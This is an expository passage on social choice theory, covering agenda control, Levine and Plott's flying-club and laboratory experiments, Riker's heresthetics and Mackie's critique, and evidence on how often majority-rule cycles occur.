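Money has a similar effect. If the setter can attach payments or local benefits to her proposals, the problem becomes manipulable under any voting rule that gives no single member a veto. With n voters and a threshold of q votes, the number of rounds she needs is n divided by n − q, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two-thirds, and a threshold of 80 votes out of 100 raises the number only to five. Roughly, she can take something in each round from the members whose votes she does not need. Public assemblies seldom divide money among their members, so this part of the theory applies more naturally to legislatures. It still shows that a supermajority rule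 can be a weak defence.

### Deadlines

In the four-option example, the organiser gets y with one round, x with two and w with three. With no limit on the number of rounds, she gets only y.

Ali and colleagues take the open-ended version from Anesi and Seidmann (2014). The process ends only when the organiser proposes the policy already in force or when members reject a proposal. If x is in force, the organiser will propose w and a majority will accept it. Members know this, so when y is in force, they treat a vote for x as a vote for w. A majority prefers y to w and therefore rejects both. Starting from z, the organiser can get only as far as y.

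When the last round is known, a setter can propose x in that round and members can be sure they will get x, because no time remains to change it. Ali and colleagues prove that, when the set of options is finite and preferences are strict, a setter never does worse with more rounds if the number of rounds is finite, and never does better with unlimited rounds than with just one. A setter therefore has an incentive to create a deadline where none exists, for instance by tying her proposal to another decision that must be made by a certain date. Keeping the end date uncertain does not help members much if everyone learns it a few rounds in advance.

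Assemblies nearly always have a deadline, since the organiser has a fixed number of weekends and a date for the report. Members could weaken the control this gives the agenda setter only if they could reopen any decision later, with no limit known in advance. One more round of reconsideration would strengthen that control, because the setter could make one more proposal.

### What the setter still needs

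Ali and colleagues show that with three or more dimensions a setter can reach her favourite policy even if members nearly agree with one another and she is far from all of them. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a small yolk restrains her. When she sets the agenda in real time, the final policy is still one that she could have reached by a chain of majority votes, with one link per round, and each link can move the policy outward by at most two yolk radii. With a yolk radius of 0.09, as in the group of 101, ten rounds would move the policy at most 1.8 units further from the centre. She would get her favourite eventually, but an assembly that holds ten votes might end long before that.

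The setter also has to know what members want. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) studies a setter who lacks this knowledge and learns from rejected proposals. She keeps proposing until the members accept something. Everyone wants policy to move in the same direction, but by different amounts. In the simplest case, a single voter decides. Suppose the default is 0 and the voter's favourite is either 1.5 or 4. A voter whose favourite is 1.5 would accept anything up to 3, and one whose favourite is 4 would accept anything up to 8. The setter wants the highest number she can get.

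If the setter can make only one offer, she must choose between 3, which is certain to pass, and 8, which passes only if the voter's favourite is 4. If she can make several, she would like to start high and come down. But a patient voter whose favourite is 4 can wait for the offer of 3, which is only one unit from her favourite. This voter will accept a higher offer only if it is no more than one unit away, so the setter can get 5 from her but not 8. With these numbers, being able to make repeated offers helps the setter if the chance that the voter's favourite is 4 is below one half, and hurts her if it is above.

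A committee may be easier to exploit than a single voter. Evdokimov models a committee whose members have equally good private information and in which at least two must agree. When that information is nearly perfect and everyone is very patient, he finds an equilibrium in which the setter does as well as if she had known everyone's preferences from the start. This is her best case, and the model has many other equilibria. He also finds that requiring more votes can help her. For example, if a well-informed member's favourite outcome is 4 and the higher threshold lowers the setter's fallback offer from 3 to 2, that member will accept up to 6 instead of 5 to avoid the fallback.

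The real-time theorem does not cover several defences against the setter. Ali and colleagues suggest that members might form voting blocs, as Dana and Farah failed to do, so that the setter cannot play them off against one another. The researchers do not know how far this would weaken her, or what would happen if a committee with its own rules controlled the agenda. *Propose or Vote* (2025) instead removes the setter's monopoly by letting every member choose whether to make a proposal.

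Evidence from legislatures is consistent with agenda setters having strong influence. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Neither finding shows that chairs get their influence by choosing proposals vote by vote. No published experiment seems to have tested the real-time theorem directly.

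## How grouping the options changes the choice: the flying club and the committee experiments

In McKelvey's theorem and the work that followed it, the agenda setter puts single policies to the vote, one against another. Groups with a long list of options rarely have time for that. Removing one option per vote from a list of 300 would take 299 votes, but nine are enough if each vote removes about half of the remaining options. Groups therefore tend to narrow the list first and choose among the remaining options later. Levine and Plott (1977) observe in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* that a committee report, a chairman, or the members by common consent may narrow the list.

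Narrowing saves time, but members then have to vote between sets of options, and whoever forms the sets is an agenda setter. An organiser sets this kind of agenda by asking an assembly to pick two themes on Saturday and write recommendations within them on Sunday. The Condorcet winner wins any series of sincere one-to-one votes, but here it can lose the first vote because of the other options in its set.

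Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who both had posts at the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California's law centre, worked out how this happens. In their working paper *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), they claimed that the grouping of options has a large effect on what a group chooses, that the effect is regular enough to model mathematically, and that it can be put to practical use, which they had already done themselves.

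### Three ways to vote between sets

In their model, an agenda is a series of splits. The agenda setter divides the options into two sets, and a majority votes to keep one. She then splits that set, and so on until one option is left. Five options allow 105 different agendas.

Sincere voting is simple when the choice is between two single options, but harder when it is between two sets. Suppose a member would get $8 if P wins, $1 if Q wins, $6 if R wins and $5 if S wins, and the vote is between {P, Q} and {R, S}. Levine and Plott considered three rules she might follow.

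- She can vote for the set that contains her favourite option, which is {P, Q}.
- She can avoid the worst, by voting against the set that contains the option she likes least. This gives {R, S}.
- She can vote for the set with the highest average. {P, Q} averages $4.50 and {R, S} averages $5.50, so this also gives {R, S}.

All three are forms of sincere voting. But if the organiser swaps Q and S, so that the vote is {P, S} against {Q, R}, every rule leads the member to {P, S}. An organiser who can guess what members like, but not how they reason about sets, will look for splits like this one, where all the rules lead to the same vote.

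In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) assume that each member follows each of the rules with some probability, so members may follow different rules. For a given split of the options, the model uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that each member votes for a set, and from that the chance that the set wins. If the votes are independent, multiplying the chances along the path to an option gives the chance that the committee chooses it. The setter can then pick the agenda that gives her preferred option the highest chance.

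### The flying club

Levine and Plott belonged to a flying club with about 65 members. The club was to meet once to decide by majority vote how many aircraft to have and of which types. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, earlier meetings had reduced the possibilities from hundreds of thousands of fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. Levine and Plott had a favourite fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

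Levine and Plott had the flying club's members vote on one feature of the fleet at a time instead of on whole fleets. Each vote eliminated every fleet without the winning feature, so the order of the items determined which fleets remained for later votes. They chose an order in which, as far as they could judge the members' opinions, the majority would keep the set containing the fleet that Levine and Plott wanted.

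One vote went 14 to 6. Thirteen members voted for two secondary planes, which would supplement the club's main type. Another vote was tied 10 to 10, so the agenda alone cannot have settled that question. Only 20 people, fewer than a third of the club's members, voted in each of the 14 to 6 and 10 to 10 votes.

The chairman tried to introduce motions that departed from the agenda, but he could not get them through. Although he was presiding, he had less control over the result than the two members who had written the list of questions. The club chose the kind of fleet those two had aimed for. According to Levine and Plott's reconstruction of the members' preferences, a different fleet was the Condorcet winner. It would have beaten the chosen fleet in a direct vote, but the club never held that vote under the agenda.

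This was one meeting, and nobody can rerun it with a different agenda to see whether the club would have bought different planes. Levine and Plott were also club members, who could vote and argue for their side like anyone else. They themselves raised the separate question of whether they should have used the agenda in this way. They then ran laboratory experiments to find out whether the club's decision had been an accident.

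### Five options and 21 voters

The experiments paid students according to which option their group chose. A student might earn several dollars if one option won and very little if another did. The options had no meaning apart from the payments, so the experimenters set, and therefore knew, each student's preferences. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, credits Plott with the idea of using such payments to compare political institutions. If two groups with the same payoffs but different procedures choose differently, the procedures are the likely cause. Palfrey says one could easily argue that laboratory experiments gave the first causal evidence that institutions matter in committee decisions, since comparisons between real political systems yield only correlations.

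Levine and Plott gave four groups of 21 students the same set of payoffs and the same five options. Each group had a different agenda, designed to lead to a particular option. The students could say little to one another about what they wanted.

Option 1 was the Condorcet winner, meaning it would have beaten each of the others one-on-one, but few students had it as their favourite. If the first vote is {1, 5} against {2, 3, 4} and every student votes for the set containing her favourite, {1, 5} loses by 18 to 3. That eliminates option 1, and the next split decides whether 2, 3 or 4 wins.

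The rankings in the next table are invented, but they have the same features and make it easy to follow the votes.

| Number of members | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
| 6 | Option 3 | Option 1 | Option 4 | Option 2 | Option 5 |
| 6 | Option 4 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 5 |
| 3 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |

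All 21 members rank option 1 first or second. It beats options 2, 3 and 4 by 15 to 6 each, and everyone prefers it to option 5. Majorities prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 2, so these three options form a cycle. If each member votes for the set containing her favourite, four agendas lead to four different winners. These agendas, like the first vote above, are illustrations, not the ones Levine and Plott used.

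| First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 5}, 18 to 3 | {2, 3} beats {4}, 15 to 6 | 2 beats 3, 15 to 6 | Option 2 |
| {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 5}, 18 to 3 | {3, 4} beats {2}, 12 to 9 | 3 beats 4, 15 to 6 | Option 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 5}, 18 to 3 | {2, 4} beats {3}, 15 to 6 | 4 beats 2, 12 to 9 | Option 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} beats {4, 5}, 15 to 6 | {1, 2} beats {3}, 15 to 6 | 1 beats 2, 15 to 6 | Option 1 |

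Option 1 loses the first vote in three of these agendas because it is mainly a second choice, and members who vote for the set containing their favourite ignore their second choices. It is also paired with option 5, everyone's last choice, so members who want to avoid the worst will reject {1, 5} too. An organiser could work against a popular compromise by grouping it with something nobody wants.

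Some agendas are more reliable than others. Suppose each member has a one-in-five chance of voting to avoid her least liked option and otherwise votes for the set containing her favourite. The first vote in the top three rows is still certain to go the organiser's way. So is the third, because both rules give the same answer when only two options are left. The second vote is less certain. When the organiser wants option 3, six members have both their favourite (option 4) and their least liked remaining option (option 3) in the set {3, 4}. That set wins only if at least five of the six vote for their favourite, which has about a 66 per cent chance of happening. Similarly, the agenda for option 4 succeeds about 98 per cent of the time, and the agenda for option 2 almost always does. So the organiser has a good deal of control over the outcome, but with these members she is more likely to get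 option 2 than option 3.

### What the four groups chose

Three of the four groups chose the option their agenda was designed to produce. The fourth took a nonbinding straw vote and then chose the Condorcet winner.

One reading is that the straw vote exposed the limits of agenda control. In the invented rankings, suppose members know that {1, 5} will lead to option 1 and {2, 3, 4} to option 3. Fifteen of the 21 prefer option 1 to option 3, so they will vote for {1, 5}, even though twelve of them have their favourite in the other set. {1, 5} would also win if members expected option 2 or 4 instead of 3. At every split, the set containing the Condorcet winner leads to that option, and a majority prefers it to whatever the other set leads to. A group that looks ahead correctly will therefore choose the Condorcet winner under any agenda of this type. On this reading, Levine and Plott's method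 works on people who cannot find out how the others will vote, and it may fail in any group that polls itself.

The other reading is that the fourth group did not test the model. The model describes members who go through a fixed series of votes with little information about one another, and this group stopped to take a straw vote. The three remaining groups all behaved as the model predicted. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it is less help to someone who wants to know about real meetings, where members can call for a show of hands whenever they like. On either reading, only one group took a straw vote, so the straw vote may not have caused the result.

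Although 84 students took part, the experiment produced only four group decisions. If each group had picked one of the five options at random, the chance that at least three of the four would pick the one the agenda was designed to produce would have been about 3 per cent. Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental", which seems fair. They claimed only that one can control a group's decision through the agenda alone "within a range of circumstances", and said that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

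### Talk, practice and looking ahead

Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) found in *Communication and Agenda Influence* that the agenda was still the predominant factor in what groups chose when members could easily discuss the decision and interact. They called this setting the chocolate pizza design. The experiment tested whether the agenda had worked so well earlier because the students could hardly talk. Theory and some related experiments had suggested that its influence would shrink as communication increased.

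Discussion, then, does not necessarily have the effect that the straw vote seems to have had, perhaps because people can talk about an issue at length without learning how many of them would vote each way in the third round. Members need to know that to look ahead, but later evidence suggests that even this information may not be enough.

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees go through a fixed series of two-way votes. Participants voted sincerely at first, but more of them voted strategically as they gained experience. Eckel and Holt told some participants how many voters there were of each preference type, and had some committees meet repeatedly with the same preferences. Repeated meetings were more likely than the public information to produce strategic voting.

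The difference makes sense, because a member who knows that seven people have one set of preferences and five have another must still work out how they will vote at each later stage and how she should vote now. Someone who has already seen the same sequence end badly doesn't need to work this out. Members of an assembly usually vote on each question only once, so they rarely have this experience. An organiser who wanted to protect them would probably do better to rehearse the whole series of votes, so that they can see where it ends, than to hand out a summary of everyone's opinions.

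Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, noted that many formal theories assume that legislators and school board members vote strategically, with little evidence that they do. In their own experiments, which used a simplified agenda, strategic voting was also far from universal among untrained voters. People can learn to vote strategically, however. *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which projects to fund. Different agendas lead the class through a majority cycle and into too much public spending, and in the discussion afterwards the students work out how to manipulate the result. This is a teaching exercise, not a hypothesis test, but it suggests that members of an assembly could grasp the problem in an afternoon if someone showed it to them.

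### When members write the proposals

In all these experiments, somebody else had fixed the agenda. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, removed the agenda setter. Groups of five chose a point on a blackboard, and each member earned more the closer the chosen point was to her own ideal point. Any member could propose a new point once the experimenter recognised her, and it replaced the one in force if a majority preferred it. The session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

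In some series, the members' ideal points met Plott's symmetry condition, so one policy was unbeaten. Groups ended at or near that policy, and the theory that predicted it consistently performed best of the many that Fiorina and Plott compared. When Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly, there was no longer an unbeaten policy, but groups still stopped surprisingly close to where the earlier ones had.

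This does not count against McKelvey's theorem, since these groups had no agenda setter. The change in the ideal points was also small, so the yolk stayed small. Fiorina and Plott's groups are therefore good evidence that majority rule does not become chaotic when opinion is nearly balanced and anyone may propose. They are much weaker evidence about a group whose opinions fall into three distant camps, or one whose organiser writes all the proposals.

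The results also depended on the rule for ending a session and on the size of the payments. Some other researchers had ended their sessions as soon as one proposal had beaten five rivals. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed the outcome in 17 of their 40 experiments, assuming that members behaved the same way under it. Groups playing for high stakes behaved quite differently from groups playing for low ones, which is a reason for caution about experiments, and perhaps also consultations, in which participants have little at stake.

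Researchers have reused the design many times. Jan Sauermann used it in 2016 to study whether unbeaten policies are stable, with sessions of up to twenty rounds. In *Stopping rules for majority voting* (2018), Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues used it to test whether it matters who decides when voting ends. They recruited 245 people, mostly students, and divided them into 49 groups of five. Members could see each other's ideal points. In each round, the computer picked a member at random to propose a point, and the group voted between that point and the current policy.

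Some groups could adjourn by majority vote, others had 15 minutes, and in the rest one member acted as chair and decided alone when to stop. Dougherty and colleagues gave this role to the member whose ideal point was furthest from the unbeaten policy, so that her interests would conflict with the usual prediction. She had one vote like everyone else and no special right to make proposals.

Groups that voted on when to adjourn and groups that stopped after 15 minutes reached much the same results, though in theory they should have differed. If the end is known, the first person chosen to propose should wait until the last seconds and then offer her own ideal point, which a majority would prefer to the initial policy. Giving the chair the right to adjourn made a clear difference. Outcomes moved towards the chair's ideal point, and these groups could go on for more than three times as many rounds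 as the others. A chair can refuse to stop while she dislikes the policy in force, and stop as soon as she likes it. But the chairs who kept their groups voting longest did not end up with outcomes closer to their ideal points. Other members can go on voting as before, and the chair also has to sit through the extra rounds.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only eight or nine groups, but its direction was the same whether or not the group had an unbeaten policy. An organiser who decides when an assembly has discussed a recommendation enough has a similar power, even if the members write all of the text.

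Fiorina and Plott took seriously the objection that a laboratory is artificial, and thought the only convincing answer would be results that proved useful outside it. A more specific problem for public assemblies is that the payments fixed what each participant wanted, so the groups were, as Fiorina and Plott put it, making decisions and not solving problems. The experiments can therefore show how an agenda affects a group whose preferences are settled, but not how it affects people who are still making up their minds about, say, whether an AI system should care about livestock.

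### Chairs who control only the order

Many assemblies vote yes or no on a series of separate recommendations, and may adopt any number of them, instead of choosing one option from a list. The order of these votes should not matter if members are selfish and rational and cannot make binding deals. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) show in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* that the order does matter when people return favours.

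Their committees had three members and three proposals. Each proposal gave six points to one member and took two points from each of the others, so a purely selfish majority would vote down every one. If all three passed, however, each member would gain two points overall. Members could not talk or make agreements, but one could vote for another's proposal in the hope of getting a vote in return.

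The order of the proposals matters because members may support one another's proposals in the hope of being repaid later. When the first proposal comes up, the two members who do not benefit from it still have their own to come, so both have a reason to support it. By the third, those other members have nothing left to gain, and it passes only if people repay earlier help. In two of the four treatments, the computer chose the order at random, and in the other two a chair chose it. Fischbacher and Schudy also varied whether members could see how each person had voted or only the result.

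The data came from 225 participants at the University of Konstanz, who each played 12 rounds with changing partners. Most chairs used the order to favour their own proposal and gained from it, particularly when the votes were public. Members who benefited from the chosen order supported the chair's proposal more often. Those whose proposals came last supported it less often, mostly when the ballot was secret, but the drop was too small to give chairs a reason to stop favouring their own proposals. The chairs also returned favours more often than other members did, and committees with a chair passed more proposals than committees with a random order. Every proposal that passes adds two points to the group's total, so the chair's control was not simply a loss for everyone else.

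Going first is an advantage here, but in the three-way cycle sincere voting favoured the option that came last. The strongest place on the programme depends on whether the items compete with one another.

In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) studied committees that also voted on a known series of separate proposals, but in which each member had one bonus vote to add to any proposal she chose. Nobody knew how much the others cared about each proposal, so a chair who controlled the order could use it to signal her priorities. In the laboratory, participants had trouble using the order as a signal and mostly cast the bonus vote on whatever mattered most to them. They earned practically the same as they would have without a chair controlling the order.

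The two experiments differ in several ways, so they do not establish why their results differ, but the most likely reason is that participants had different information. Fischbacher and Schudy's participants knew exactly who gained from each proposal and, in the open ballots, who had helped them, while Casella's participants knew neither.

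## Changing what a dispute is about: Riker's heresthetics and its critics

The organisers and chairs described so far controlled the order of votes, the grouping of options or when to stop. Someone with none of these powers can still change a decision by raising an issue the group had not been considering. The American political scientist William Riker thought that people on the losing side often win this way. He coined the word heresthetic, from a Greek root for choosing, for the art of winning by setting up the choice people face instead of persuading them. He set out the theory in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and illustrated it with a series of stories in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986).

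Riker also concluded that nobody can read the result of a vote as the will of the people. His critics dispute both his stories and this conclusion.

### Three ways to win without persuading

Riker divided heresthetic into agenda control, strategic voting and the manipulation of dimensions. The flying club is one of his examples of agenda control. In another example, from a letter by the Roman senator Pliny the Younger, strategic voting defeated agenda control. A consul had died, either by suicide or killed by his freedmen, and the Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen. Pliny wanted to acquit them. His side was the largest group but not a majority, and the other senators were split between banishment and execution. If the Senate had first voted on whether to punish the freedmen at all, Pliny would have lost, so he argued for a single three-way vote that the largest group would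 win. The senators who favoured execution saw that acquittal would win and voted for banishment, which won instead.

A losing side manipulates dimensions by introducing a new respect in which the options differ, which splits the majority. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, who became Riker's most thorough critic, gives a numerical example in *Strategic voting and agenda control* (2003), a chapter of his book *Democracy Defended*. In a group, 60 per cent prefer A to B and the other 40 per cent prefer B. The minority then raises a new issue in the form of a third option, C. Now 60 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and 70 per cent prefer C to A. Only one set of strict rankings fits these figures.

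| Share of the group | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 30% | C | A | B |
| 40% | B | C | A |

The minority proposes C against A, and C wins. It then proposes B against C, and B wins. The group has adopted B, although 60 per cent of its members still prefer A to B, as they did before anyone mentioned C.

As Mackie points out, the trick works only if something stops the majority from proposing A again, since A would beat B. It also requires the members who like C best to vote sincerely. If they look ahead, they will see that a vote for C leads to B, their last choice, and vote for A instead.

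### A clause for the Seventeenth Amendment

Until 1913, state legislatures chose US senators. The House of Representatives had long wanted voters to elect senators directly, but the Senate resisted until 1911, according to the civic education site Annenberg Classroom. Riker attributed part of the delay to Chauncey Depew, a Republican senator from New York who opposed the reform. In 1902 Depew proposed adding a clause that would have given Congress power to set uniform voting qualifications and oversee how states ran the elections. Many Southern Democrats wanted direct elections, but their states were keeping Black citizens from voting, and they preferred no reform to one that let Congress intervene.

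The groups and rankings below follow Riker's account, but the numbers are invented. There are 90 senators, and a constitutional amendment needs 60 votes.

| Group | Senators | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who want direct elections | 35 | Reform with the clause | Reform without it | No reform |
| Democrats who want direct elections | 30 | Reform without the clause | No reform | Reform with it |
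| Opponents of direct elections | 25 | No reform | Reform with the clause | Reform without it |

Without the clause, the reform passes by 65 votes to 25. If Depew proposes the clause, the Senate adds it by 60 to 30 and then rejects the amended reform, which only 35 senators support. He can defeat the reform without convincing anybody that direct election is a bad idea, just by introducing a second dimension, federal power over Southern elections, on which the reformers disagree.

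The Republican reformers could have stopped him by joining the Democrats to vote the clause down, which would have given them their second choice instead of their last. Riker's explanation works only if they did not look ahead, or if they could not defend a vote against protecting Black voters to their constituents, much like the Northern Democrats who voted for the Powell amendment. Mackie's chapter on the case, *Assuming irrational actors*, objects, as its title suggests, that Riker's explanation treats the actors as irrational.

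Another, simpler explanation for the delay is that sitting senators owed their seats to the state legislatures, and slightly more than a third of them could block a constitutional amendment even without Depew's clause.

By 1911, at least 29 states were nominating senators in party primaries or general elections, and that year two-thirds of the Senate voted for a version of the reform sponsored by Joseph Bristow of Kansas. Bristow's version kept Congress's existing power to regulate Senate elections, which the House had voted to remove, so the reform eventually passed with some federal oversight. The states then ratified it in less than eleven months. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Seventeenth Amendment* (2006) reports that the vote was unanimous in 52 of the 72 state chambers that ratified it. If Depew did manipulate the Senate, he only delayed a popular reform, by about nine years.

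### Nerve gas and the Senate's dignity

In 1970 the US government planned to ship nerve gas from Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control, to the Pacific Northwest. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington State, wanted Congress to forbid the shipment, but few senators from other regions had much reason to care about the risk to his state. Magnuson argued that the shipment was connected to negotiations over returning Okinawa to Japan, and that the president was ignoring the Senate's constitutional role in making treaties. Many senators who were indifferent to the local danger cared about the Senate's powers, and Magnuson won.

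Riker treats this as the same kind of manoeuvre as Depew's, but Depew won by changing the proposal, which did not require any senator to change his ranking of the options. Magnuson left the proposal as it was and gave senators a new reason to vote for it. His vote had only two options, so there could be no majority cycle, and the majority that voted for his ban preferred it to the shipment when they voted.

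The claim that Magnuson won without changing anyone's mind is therefore only partly true. The senators' views on nerve gas may not have changed, but their view of what the vote was about had. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, discusses a similar case in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006). A woman prefers cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, because disarming while war is possible would mean surrender. If hot war becomes impossible, she prefers disarmament to cold war. Dowding argues that her preferences are consistent despite appearances, because "disarmament" no longer means surrender. Similarly, a speaker who raises a new dimension can change what an option means to the people choosing it.

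Whether this is manipulation or ordinary argument seems to depend on whether the new consideration is relevant. If the president was bypassing the Senate, senators were right to take that into account. Even if Magnuson only used the treaty as a pretext, he won the votes of people who sincerely cared about it.

### Slavery and the election of 1860

Riker's most ambitious case is the election of Abraham Lincoln. For decades, the Democrats had won most national elections with a coalition of Northern and Southern farming interests. Riker argues that their opponents kept looking for an issue that would break up this coalition and found one in the question of slavery in the western territories. In 1860 the Democrats split and ran two candidates, and Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the popular vote. Riker reconstructed the voters' preferences and concluded that there was a majority cycle among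 the leading candidates.

The split in the Democratic vote did not elect Lincoln by itself, because he won outright majorities in enough states to carry the electoral college even if a single opponent had received every vote cast against him. A united Democratic party might have attracted more voters, but that is harder to establish than the effect of combining the votes actually cast.

The case also shows that raising a new dimension can be right. Politicians had kept slavery out of national contests as far as they could because it threatened their coalitions, and an agenda that left it out was no more neutral than one that included it.

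### Why Riker thought votes do not reveal the popular will

Riker used "populism" for the view that government should do what the people want, and that voting reveals what they want. Dowding finds two arguments against it in Riker's book. One relies on Arrow's theorem. The other is that different voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, and there is no independent way to tell which winner is the people's choice.

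Riker also argues that people can manipulate any voting rule, by controlling the agenda or by voting strategically. This argument answers a populist who might say that a group should adopt one good rule and treat its results as the popular will. Dowding gives an example, adapted from Mackie, in which five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians have to choose one drink for a reception. They use the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

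With six drinks on the list, of which only beer is alcoholic, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. An organiser who wants alcohol then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, while the theologians rank them at the bottom, below beer. This widens beer's lead over coffee on the business school's ballots but leaves coffee's lead on the theologians' ballots unchanged, so beer now wins by 61 to 56. If the theologians realise what the organiser is doing, they can put beer last, below drinks they like even less, and coffee wins by 56 to 45.

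Coffee wins both the original vote and the vote in which both sides manipulate, so the result alone does not show whether anyone manipulated the vote. Riker thought this was true of voting in general. In a passage Mackie quotes, he wrote that "manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they are manipulated" and that unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless too, because nobody can tell them from manipulated ones.

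What Riker called the liberal view of democracy requires elections only to let voters remove officials who perform badly, not to express a common will. The threat of removal gives officials a reason to behave well.

### Mackie's reply

In 1958 Riker thought cycles were common but hard to detect, but by 1982 he accepted that they were "quite rare" unless someone contrived them, because even mild agreement about the dimension of a dispute guarantees a Condorcet winner. His case then depended on politicians who deliberately create cycles on major issues.

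In *New dimensions* (2003), the chapter that completes his case studies, Mackie argues that such manipulation would undermine democracy only if it were "frequent, harmful, and irremediable". He examines more than a dozen alleged cycles and manipulations and concludes that every one of Riker's examples is mistaken.

Mackie's *More of Riker's cycles debunked* (2003) disputes Riker's account of how the convention that wrote the US Constitution decided on a method for choosing the country's executive. Riker found a cycle among three options: election by both chambers of the legislature voting together, election by the two chambers voting separately, and selection by electors in the states. He concluded that electors won only because their supporters wanted more strongly to win. Mackie replies that Riker treated similar proposals as identical. If delegates approve one version of a plan and later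 reject a slightly different one, a historian who counts both as the same plan will record a reversal that never happened. When Mackie counts the versions separately, he finds no cycle.

He also notes that the convention referred the question to a committee dominated by supporters of electors. Even if there was no cycle, the choice of the committee's members may have influenced the result, which is a form of agenda control.

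Dowding thinks this detailed historical work is the best part of Mackie's book, and he accepts two of Mackie's logical objections. First, the manipulation of some results does not make every result untrustworthy, just as mishearing one sentence does not mean that a person can never be sure what anyone says. Second, Riker claimed both that votes do not reveal people's preferences and that manipulators succeed, but a manipulator needs a good idea of what those preferences are.

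Dowding is less impressed by Mackie's handling of the flying club. Mackie sets the case aside because he finds it distasteful, which Dowding considers a poor reason for ignoring a clear example of agenda manipulation. Dowding thinks the manipulation worked because Levine and Plott knew more than the other members.

Mackie's argument that manipulation rarely succeeds relies heavily on professional politicians being too shrewd to fall for it. They know one another's positions, and a legislature that makes a mistake can return to the subject, as the Senate did with direct elections. The members of the flying club, by contrast, met once to decide and did not know what the agenda was designed to do. People who attend a public assembly for a few weekends are in much the same position, and they cannot correct the result unless somebody reconvenes them.

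### How often majorities cycle

Riker and Mackie had little direct evidence about how often cycles occur. Ranked ballots, and surveys that ask people to rate every party or candidate, now provide much more.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) checked nearly 2,000 ranked elections and more than 22,000 online polls for a Condorcet winner. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys of 424,413 people, taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries.

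| Data | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked elections in the United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Surveys after parliamentary elections | 212 | 0 |
| Surveys after presidential elections | 41 | 1 (2.4%) |
| Online polls, mostly small | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The two American cycles were narrow. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes.

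Barbaro and Kurella found only one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also drew 10,000 random resamples from each survey to see whether chance could have hidden a cycle. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the resamples contained one. From earlier research on national elections, they identify only two probable cycles, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (2016) reports another possible cycle, among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker, in 2015 polls of Republican voters.

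Mackie seems to be right that cycles are rare in mass elections. Contrived cycles also seem to be rare there, since hardly any cycles appear even though party politicians have strong reasons to look for issues that divide their opponents' supporters.

The online polls are a closer match for an assembly. Among those with a Condorcet winner, the average had 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the others may have ended in ties, which are common in small groups, so 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often cycles occur. Larger groups are also much more likely to have a Condorcet winner. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports a finding by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, that 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least ten votes had one, compared with 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

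How often a strict Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent of a varied collection of elections had one, but only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities did. The collection also treats Formula 1 races and seasons as elections, so it is better evidence about rankings in general than about political opinion.

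All these figures concern short lists of candidates, parties or other fixed options. The political scientist Sean Ingham argues in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013) that we can learn little from them about decisions on budgets or combinations of tax rates. Such decisions have infinitely many options that differ in two or more dimensions, so they almost never have a Condorcet winner, as with McKelvey's points on a map.

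Ingham also thinks that Mackie misreads the laboratory evidence. To argue against the chaos theorems, Mackie cites committee experiments in which groups settled on a policy. But in some of those groups, every policy could be beaten by another. In Ingham's terms, their preferences formed a cycle even though the groups did not cycle over time.

An assembly that chooses among four draft rules is closer to the elections in the table, but one that decides how strict several rules should be is closer to Ingham's budget. In that second case, the low rate of cycles in elections is little reassurance. An organiser can also influence a result without a cycle, as the yes-or-no vote on a single draft showed.

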